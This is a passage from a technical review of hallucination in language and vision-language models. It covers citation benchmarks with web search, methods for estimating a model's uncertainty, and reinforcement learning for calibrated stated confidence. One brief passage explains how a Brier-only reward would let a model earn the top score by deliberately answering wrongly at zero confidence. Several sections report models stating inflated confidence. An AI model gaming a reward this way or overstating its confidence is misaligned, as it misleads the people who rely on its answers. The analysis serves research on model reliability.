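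HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model writes the follow-up questions, and each conversation lasts three turns in all. The model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims. For the three non-coding subjects, an automatic judge extracts individual claims, searches the web, opens the sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For coding, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and grades the response as a whole.

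The table shows hallucination rates in percent, without and with web search, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

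Search made two of the eight results worse, though both increases are small enough to be chance. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* website gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is accurate for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2.

On the research questions, the two checks measure separately whether a model finds a correct source and whether that source supports its claim. With search, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its rate of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, so they often cited papers without reading them in full. The researchers think the two models differ because Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research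 papers.

These rates also count true statements with the wrong citation as hallucinations, so they are not the share of statements that are false. Without search, the models had to cite from memory, so part of the improvement may come from better citations rather than better facts. Errors can also persist through a conversation, since 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. A search that corrects only the latest answer would leave those earlier references in the model's input.

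### Can search check every sentence?

One objection to relying on search is that there is too much to check. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to extract and check the roughly 120 claims in the ten answers that Fan and colleagues used to validate their judge. Fan and colleagues also consider obscure facts an inherent difficulty, because new ones keep appearing.

But automatic search is cheap. The search calls for those ten answers cost about $0.11, less than a tenth of a cent per claim, plus the cost of a language model to read the results. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better source checking to reduce unsupported details. For a legal brief or a medical summary, an extra cent or so for searches is trivial. For a service that writes a billion answers a day, the same searches would cost about $11 million a day, so it would have to choose which claims to check.

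Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than price. The judge agreed with the students 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, so an answer with 12 claims would contain one or two disputed verdicts. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, which suggests that some claims were hard to judge. Web search also cannot check what a private photograph shows.

### Experiments that would settle when to retrieve

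The most informative experiment would ask one model the same visual questions with no passage, with the passage that the search returned, with the correct passage, and with a passage about a lookalike. Huang's review recommends a similar swap of true and false passages for text models. The results would provide a value for every term in the formula above. They should include how many wrong answers retrieval corrected and how many right answers it spoiled, because those counts determine the maximum gain from any system for filtering evidence.

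For MMA-RAG, the next step is to train the classifier on one benchmark and test it on another, to see whether it recognises harmful evidence or only the kinds of question that benefit from search. Usefulness ranking needs a test in which every candidate is a lookalike and the right choice is to use none. MODE-RAG needs tests with reliable passages, and with videos not selected by its own risk measure.

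In a separate test by Fan and colleagues with 350 short questions, models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but guess about real, obscure ones. Searching would help most with the obscure ones, but a system that decides beforehand whether to search might skip them. An experiment could compare three triggers at the same number of searches: the model's confidence, an estimate of how obscure the subject is, and random choice. If neither of the first two beat random choice, developers would do better to search for every factual question and focus on filtering the results.

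## How can a multimodal model's uncertainty be estimated?

Researchers estimate a multimodal model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to its words, its stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, or the activity inside its network. Each approach works well on some tests, but none is reliable across models and kinds of question. A few of the best scores may reflect simple cues such as the length of an answer.

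### Three ways to score an estimate

Suppose a model answers 20 questions about photographs. It gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 50% confidence, of which five are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.15.

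The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, while at 50% every answer adds 0.25:

Brier score = (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.29.

AUROC compares each of the 11 right answers with each of the 9 wrong ones, which makes 99 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30 pairs and ties in 49, and a tie counts as half:

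AUROC = (30 + 24.5) / 99 = 0.55, where chance is 0.50.

A model that gave all 20 answers 55% confidence would have a perfect ECE of 0, because 11 of the 20 (55%) are correct, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.25, better than the example's 0.29, so a good Brier score doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. Dividing every confidence in the example by ten would leave AUROC at 0.55 and raise ECE to 0.48.

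### Word probabilities and stated confidence

The estimate that needs the least computation uses the token probabilities that the model already produces. If "opened in 1989" consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.6, multiplying them gives the phrase a probability of 0.51. This product penalises long answers, and phrasings with the same meaning, such as "1989" and "in 1989", split the probability between them. Averaging over tokens removes the length penalty but gives "in" as much weight as the year. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) describes a score that weights tokens partly by how well the image supports them. This score outperformed the plain token scores.

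Asking the model how confident it is takes only a few extra tokens. It also works when a company hides the token probabilities, as Google does for the Gemini models that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *VLM-UQBench*. The usual complaint is that models overstate their confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token confidence on multiple-choice questions. It defines token confidence as the probability of the chosen option's label, and stated confidence as the percentage the model writes beside that option.

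| Model and test | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, ConBench | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ConBench | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

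GPT-4o's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than its token confidence was on all three tests, but its token confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. Formatting may explain some of this, because Dang and colleagues entered 50% whenever a model left the number out. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence did for four of the open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

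One of their results, GPT-4o's token ECE of 0.55 on the diagram test AI2D, looks like an error. They attribute it to the difficulty of the task, but their precision–recall figures imply that GPT-4o answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A fault in reading GPT-4o's answers seems a more likely cause.

Dang and colleagues also combine token confidence and stated confidence in a logistic regression, along with the agreement between them and two measures of how concentrated the option probabilities are. The weights cannot be negative, so raising any input never lowers the result. A final constant shifts the average confidence to match the accuracy. Compared with the better of the two original scores, ECE fell in all 15 combinations of five open models and the three tests in the table, while AUROC rose in 8 and fell in 7. The method therefore corrects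 the level of confidence much more than the ranking. It also needs questions with known answers, and recalibrating the token confidence alone on those questions might achieve much of the same gain.

### Asking the same question several times

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy for text models in 2023. The model answers the same question several times, often ten, with some randomness. A second model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's share of the answers.

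If six of ten answers date the Louvre pyramid to 1989, three to 1979 and one to 1993, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

Ten answers with the same year would give 0, and ten answers with different years would give 2.30. The method works without access to the model's internals, but it requires generating ten extra answers and comparing them.

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, changed the input as well. They blurred the image to five degrees, had a small language model rephrase the question five times, and paired the blurred images with the rephrasings in order from mildest to strongest. The model answered each pair, and they marked its original answer as a hallucination if the entropy over the meanings of the five answers was above 1. With natural logarithms, this flags an answer only if no meaning is shared by at least three of the five answers.

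On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, this rule correctly classified 82.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy. The comparison is hard to interpret because the threshold is fixed. Changing the input makes the answers vary more, so the rule flags more of them, which raises accuracy if most of the model's answers are wrong. Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. It fell to 73.4% when the questions were rephrased with a 7-billion-parameter model instead of a 3-billion-parameter one, and to 74.3% with a narrower range of blur. Zhang and colleagues report these variations on the same questions as the main result, so 82.1% is probably an overestimate.

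### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Repeated sampling measures only how the model spreads its probability across answers. Suppose a model is asked the color of a black banana in a photograph, and a language prior leads it to give "yellow" a probability of 99%. All ten samples will be "yellow" about 90% of the time, and the estimated semantic entropy will then be zero even though the answer is wrong.

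A confident misreading of the image has the same effect. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a bag that a model called a "pouch" in every sample. When they added slight noise to the image, the model answered "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". They also examined wrong answers on VILP, a set of images that contradict what the text leads a model to expect. Where the model's internal representation of the image was most confident, repeated sampling produced little variation in these wrong answers, but adding noise raised the entropy.

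Visual semantic entropy changes only the image. The model answers the same question about ten noisy copies of the image, and the score is the average difference in meaning between groups of answers, weighted by group size. The paper proposing the method reports that rephrasing a question shifted the combined representation of image and question nearly five times as far as adding noise to the image did, so disagreement among answers in a method like VL-Uncertainty may mostly reflect the wording. The table shows AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on A-OKVQA, which requires common sense and general knowledge.

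| Model | Stated confidence | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Adding noise to the images accounts for most of the improvement. Ordinary semantic entropy's score rose from 0.70 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the ten samples came from noisy images, a change developers can easily make.

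It is less clear that the gain comes from visual ambiguity. Huy and colleagues also added noise only to the objects named in the question and answers, which gave an AUROC of 0.79, or only to the rest of the picture, which gave 0.75. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 0.71 without noise. Over half of the gain therefore remained when the noise missed the relevant objects.

Adding noise to an image also cannot reveal that an answer never depended on the image. Leng and colleagues found that noise made models more likely to choose the usual colour of a banana, so a model that already answers "yellow" would keep doing so. On VILP, visual semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy, and for Gemma3-4B the two were nearly equal. Detecting answers that ignore the image requires comparing them with the model's answers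 when it is given a different image or none.

### Reading the network's internal state

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk of hallucination before the model writes anything. The model processes the image and question once, and a probe predicts from one internal vector whether the answer will contain a hallucination. They trained probes for eight open models on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and it agreed with the human consensus on 97% of a sample of 200.

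Probes that read the last position of the question in the final layer averaged an AUROC of 0.87. Those that read only the image encoder's output averaged 0.69, so most of the useful signal appears after the network has combined image and question. A probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to run, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a typical answer.

The pooled figure probably overstates how well a probe can detect errors in individual answers. Some kinds of question produce far more errors than others, so a probe can score well partly by identifying the kind of question. The average AUROC was 0.69 within the knowledge and identity category and 0.46, worse than chance, within the time and video category. Kogilathota and colleagues also trained and tested their probes on random portions of the same benchmarks, and they list generalisation to other tasks as a limitation.

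The Prelim Attention Score, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, can be computed while a model writes a caption. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) reason that a model is more likely to have invented an object if it names the object because of its own earlier words rather than the image. When the model writes an object's name, the score sums the attention from that token to the words already written, averaged over the heads of the first layer. It requires no training or extra run, but it does require access to the attention weights.

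Across three 7-billion-parameter models and two image collections, the score had an average AUROC of 0.85 for detecting invented objects. A score based on attention to the image averaged 0.80, and the entropy of the next token averaged 0.67. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tested dependence on the image directly by comparing the model's prediction with its average prediction for many other images. The best version of this test reached 0.82, but it required an extra run for every image in the comparison.

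The proposed score may simply reflect an object's position in the caption. Attention to earlier words tends to grow as the caption gets longer, so if invented objects also tend to come late, position alone would predict them. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the marker that starts the text, which carries no information about the image, did almost as well as the score (0.83 against 0.84). Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would show whether position explains the result. *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) lists medical imaging and engineering diagrams among the laboratory's possible uses, but the experiments covered only everyday objects in captions.

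### The answer-length problem

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 14 estimators and nine models, though they didn't run every estimator on every model. They used VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, and selected cases where the image was poor, the question was unclear, or the two did not match. Their AUROC measures how well an estimator separates these inputs from clean ones, so it doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

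With Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy scored 0.81 at detecting poor images, 0.83 at detecting unclear questions, and 0.75 at detecting mismatches between image and question. Mismatches were the hardest of the three problems to detect on eight of the nine models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of the whole answer did about as well as semantic entropy and required no extra samples.

Answer length, which isn't a measure of uncertainty, could score even higher. For poor images with Gemma 4 12B, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Gemma refused to answer 71% of the questions about poor images but only 3% of those about clean images, and a refusal with an explanation differs in length from a short answer. After controlling for length, the best sampling-based score fell to 0.67 for Gemma and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

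The benchmark also includes two estimators that hide or remove visual evidence. VAUQ masks important regions of the image, which raised the AUROC of its entropy score by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the same score without masking. BICR, a trained probe that uses comparisons with a blind image, reached an AUROC of 0.90 for poor images but 0.54 when the image and question did not fit.

### A poor image or missing knowledge

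Suppose a model gives five different dates for the opening of a building in a photograph. The photograph may be too blurred to identify the building, or the model may recognise the building but not know when it opened. A sharper photograph would help in the first case and a search in the second, but semantic entropy could be the same in both. Statisticians call uncertainty in the data aleatoric and uncertainty in the model epistemic. The boundary between them is not fixed, because a user can often reduce uncertainty in the data by taking another photograph.

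Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a series of tests to separate the cases. They first ask the model whether the picture shows the correct entity, then repeat the question with three wrong names. A model that passes recognises the entity. If it still answers the original question wrongly, they ask that question again with the entity's name included. A right answer now means the model knew the fact but could not recall it from the picture. For example, one model recognised a pale tussock moth but placed its native range in North America instead of Europe and Asia. To produce poor images, they blur or otherwise damage pictures the model had recognised until it no longer recognises them.

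They then trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model answered. They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, where the score expected by chance depends on how common each outcome is.

| Distinction | Best probe | Best standard uncertainty score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged image or unknown entity | 97.0 | 34.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong, once recognised | 62.7 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
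| Unknown fact or failed recall | 53.5 | 52.4 | 49.8 |

Standard scores such as semantic entropy and token probability hardly distinguished a damaged image from an unfamiliar subject. They were nearly as poor at predicting whether the model would get the fact right after recognising the subject, which a system would need to know before searching. The probe's score of 97.0 calls for caution because every image in one class was digitally damaged and none in the other was, so the probe may have learned to detect the damage. Vo and colleagues describe this part as a controlled stress test. Even the best probe could barely distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it failed to recall.

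### Comparisons still missing

The published comparisons cover different parts of the field. Huy and colleagues tested sampling methods but not probes or attention scores, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues left out semantic entropy, and Dang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues tested the methods designed for images mainly on two open models and compared each method only with a simpler version of itself. A fair test would run every estimator on the same answers, labelled right or wrong, with the same amount of computation. For example, it would compare ten samples with one probe plus nine further attempts at the question. It should also report how well answer length, word position and question type predict errors on their own.

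Most of these studies report only how well a score ranks answers, not how well it is calibrated. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so it has no expected calibration error (ECE) until someone converts it to one using questions with known answers. A developer who wants a model to decline to answer when its confidence is below 80% needs that probability. Probes and attention scores also remain untested on the leading closed models, because only the models' developers can read their internal states.

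Separating uncertainty caused by poor images from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge requires natural photographs. Researchers could collect sharp and badly taken pictures of the same landmarks, some famous and some obscure, and ask the model the same factual question about each. An estimator that distinguishes the two causes should attribute uncertainty about famous landmarks to poor photographs and uncertainty about obscure ones to missing knowledge, even when the picture is sharp.

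## Can a model be trained to state how likely it is to be right?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy on questions like those it trained on. The gap is much wider on unfamiliar questions, and a model can learn to match its confidence to its accuracy without checking what it wrote about the image.

### A reward for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

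reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. A wrong answer at 0.9 confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer at 0.2 earns only −0.04. A right answer earns 0.99 at 0.9 confidence and 0.36 at 0.2.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

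The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 0.9 gives 0.27. The highest possible average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other scoring rules can lose that second property. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn the maximum score by deliberately giving a wrong answer at zero confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier score, but not with the logarithmic score, another common rule, whose penalties have no upper limit. With the logarithmic score, a model that has an even chance of being right and honestly states 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0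 it would earn for a deliberate error at zero confidence.

### Learning from a group of answers

Damani and colleagues trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 32 in their experiments, and the program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. The group average replaces the second network that older methods train to predict rewards. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Damani and colleagues left this step out because omitting it might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration.

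Suppose the group has only four answers. The last column shows the advantages under the ordinary reward of 1 or 0.

| Answer | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | Ordinary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Right, confidence 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.94 | −0.5 |

RLCR penalizes confident errors most heavily. It also lets the model learn from questions it always gets wrong, where the ordinary reward would give every answer an advantage of zero.

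The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the training examples, the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs. On HotpotQA, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% versus 63.0%). Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

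### VL-Calibration: one score for seeing, one for reasoning

A model can get a question about a chart wrong because it misread a bar, or because it read the bars correctly and added them up wrongly. One confidence score does not distinguish the two. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore trained vision-language models to write a description of the image and then a chain of reasoning, and to rate each separately from 0 to 10. The program rescales the two ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them with the harmonic mean:

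overall confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning).

The harmonic mean of ratings of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower rating, so a high rating for reasoning cannot fully make up for a low rating for reading the image. But it is not the probability that both steps succeed. If the model had a 90% chance of reading the image correctly and then a 30% chance of reasoning correctly, both would succeed only 27% of the time. The ratings are therefore best read as scores that training has adjusted until their harmonic mean fits the model's accuracy.

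The overall confidence can use the RLCR reward, because the answer is either right or wrong. The visual rating has no such label, since nobody has checked the descriptions. Xiao and colleagues construct a substitute from two measurements:

- They hide a random 80% of the image patches and measure how much the model's token probabilities for the description change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large change means that the description depends on the image.
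- They calculate the average entropy of the token probabilities with the full image. Low entropy means that the model strongly prefers one wording.

The visual certainty signal is

S = log(divergence) − log(entropy).

With natural logarithms, a description with a divergence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.1 has an S of 1.6, and one with a divergence of 0.05 and an entropy of 0.5 has an S of −2.3. If a model calls a black banana yellow because bananas usually are, hiding the picture should hardly change the word, so S would be low even though the model gives the word a high probability. In a test where Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, S separated the right ones from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75.

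The program then compares each S with the others in the same training batch and converts it to a target between 0 and 1 for the visual rating. An average description gets a target of 0.5 whether the batch contains sharp photographs or illegible ones. The model therefore learns which descriptions are more certain than others, but not how often they are right.

Finally, the method adjusts the penalty on descriptions that lead to below-average rewards, increasing it by up to 10% for tokens with low visual certainty and reducing it by up to 10% for tokens with high certainty.

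### What the training achieved

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, most of them mathematical. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.401 to 0.071 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training of the 4B model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
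| None | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| RLCR with two ratings | 70.1% | 0.68 | 0.164 |
| Two ratings, entropy signal | 68.8% | 0.72 | 0.119 |
| Two ratings, masking signal | 70.9% | 0.72 | 0.124 |
| Two ratings, both signals | 71.5% | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |

RLCR alone accounts for almost four fifths of the fall in ECE. Splitting the confidence in two had almost no effect until the visual rating had its own target. Using both signals did not lower ECE more than entropy alone did, but it improved accuracy and AUROC. Xiao and colleagues also report that training with only one signal was unstable.

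They also compared the models' average confidence on DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered it from 0.93 to 0.70 in the original model, from 0.94 to 0.53 after RLCR, and from 0.83 to 0.22 after VL-Calibration. This is good evidence that the trained confidence responds to a missing image, at least on mathematics problems.

### Does confidence depend on what the model wrote?

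Yang, Han and colleagues (*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects the description and reasoning that precede it. They swapped in a different description of the image, kept the image, question, reasoning and answer the same, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the confidence scores 0 to 10 shifted. The measure runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, and they treated anything up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged.

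On four mathematical benchmarks, replacing the description left the 4B model's confidence nearly unchanged in about 40% of cases before VL-Calibration and in 82–90% after it. The increase was much smaller for the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

Part of the increase may come from the measurement. The trained model states two confidence ratings instead of the original's one, and Yang and colleagues averaged the shifts in both. If a new description moved the visual rating by 0.18 but did not change the reasoning rating, the average shift would be 0.09, which would count as nearly unchanged. Reporting the visual rating separately would show whether it depends on the description it applies to.

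In a second experiment, they blocked the 4B models' attention to a growing share of their own description and reasoning. Confidence fell modestly as the blocked share grew to 75%, then returned to about its original level or above when all the text was blocked. Neither model was trained on such inputs, so the final rise is hard to interpret.

The third experiment looked at phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of the trained 4B model's responses. Confidence did not systematically fall after them. This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments provide, because a model that rechecks its work may correct a mistake, which would justify higher confidence.

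### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues turned the first two experiments into a measure called the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), where the trajectory is everything the model writes before its confidence. It has two versions:

TGS-self = average confidence with the trajectory − average confidence with it hidden

TGS-pair = average confidence with a correct trajectory − average confidence with a flawed one.

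For TGS-pair, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote correct trajectories for questions from ten benchmarks. Each flawed version of a trajectory has an error in only one of three parts. Either a smaller model inserted one false observation or one reasoning error, or a simple program changed the answer.

| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
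| 8B, original | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Calibration improved greatly while both versions of the score fell. A perfectly calibrated model that makes full use of its reasoning would have a TGS-self of zero, so Yang and colleagues are mistaken to read a value near zero as a sign that the model ignores its trajectory, and a negative value as something worse. For example, a model that answers half of its questions correctly might give the right answers 90% confidence and the wrong ones 10% after reading its own reasoning, but give every answer 50% when the reasoning is hidden. Its average confidence is 50% both times, so TGS-self is zero, even though the model needs the reasoning to tell right answers from wrong ones. The fall in TGS-self could mean only that the model had stopped being overconfident after reading its own reasoning.

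TGS-pair doesn't have this flaw and is the stronger evidence. The trained 8B model was only 6.5 percentage points more confident in a correct trajectory than in a flawed one, and false descriptions of the image changed its confidence least. A small change is partly reasonable, because the model still had the image, and the final answer stayed correct in the pairs with a false observation or faulty reasoning. A model that ignored a false description and checked the image should remain confident in the answer, but it should not keep a high visual rating for the description.

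The score has also been tested only on small models and mostly on mathematical questions with checkable answers. The trajectories come from other models, so they may not resemble the tested models' own mistakes. The InternVL model that Yang and colleagues added as a check also uses a Qwen language model. Rebuilding the correct trajectories with smaller generators still left TGS-pair below 0.1 in every case.

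### What a low ECE is still good for

A model can reach a low ECE by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right. Suppose it answers 90% of bar-chart questions and 40% of geometry questions correctly, and always gives the matching percentage as its confidence. Its ECE would be zero. A developer could use these percentages to predict the number of errors in the next thousand similar questions, or decide to send geometry questions to a person. But they would not help the developer find which geometry answers are wrong.

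The experiments by Yang and colleagues are consistent with this kind of shortcut, but they don't prove it. They show that a low ECE is weak evidence that a model has detected a particular misreading. A low ECE also may not carry over to a new set of questions, because the 40% might be 20% on harder geometry.

### Blurred and corrupted images

A model's confidence should fall when a worse image makes its answer less likely to be right. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to the parts of images that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed almost flat. They calculated confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it, but models that state a number can fail in the same way. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark of degraded medical images, found that every model it tested became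 more overconfident as the images got worse. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the medical model MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 with the real image to 95 with a blank image or no image.

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with a clear and a noisy version of the image. One part of the reward grew with the difference in the model's confidence between the two versions. The other part added the confidence if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. After training, confidence dropped much more than before when the image was noisy, partly hidden or pixelated. However, expected calibration error (ECE) on the original images of MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark, fell only from 0.646 to 0.622.

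The second part of the reward may help explain why calibration barely improved. For an answer with a probability p of being right, it pays

p × q − (1 − p) × q = (2p − 1) × q

on average. Whenever p is above one half, this is greatest at q = 1, so a model that is right 60% of the time does best by claiming certainty. The squared penalty in RLCR avoids this.

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, add two penalties to ordinary GRPO training. The ranking penalty applies unless a right answer has at least 0.05 more confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. The corruption penalty applies unless confidence is lower with a damaged image than with the clean one, by a margin that can grow with the damage. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six multiple-choice benchmarks with clean and damaged images:

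| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 62.6% | 0.330 |
| With the ranking penalty | 65.6% | 0.340 |
| With the corruption penalty | 62.0% | 0.305 |
| With both | 63.4% | 0.284 |

An ECE of 0.284 is still poor. A model can satisfy the ranking penalty by giving 95% confidence to a right answer and 90% to a wrong one, so the penalty does little to correct the overall level of confidence. Cui and colleagues prefer comparisons because a right-or-wrong label is not itself a probability, but the RLCR reward needs only these labels, because its average is highest when the model states its true probability of being right. Cui and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would be the natural measure of the ranking penalty's effect.

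Their training also demanded more caution about damaged images than the damage justified. After ordinary GRPO, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly with clean images and 61.8% with severely damaged ones, so a calibrated model would lower its confidence by about one point. Either the damage left the important details visible, or many of the questions could be answered from the text. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to the evidence itself.

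### Questions unlike the training data

Damani and colleagues also tested their HotpotQA model on six other sets of text questions, from school mathematics to obscure facts. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That was lower than the ECE of the original model (0.40) and of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (0.46), but too high for a user to take its percentages literally. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in contradictory answers also tended to add up to more than 100%.

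Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. It had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of only 0.54, so its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. In their own method, the model states its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as its confidence in its answer, q. The method subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward, proportional to (q − r)² for a right answer and to r² for a wrong one. ECE fell to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54.

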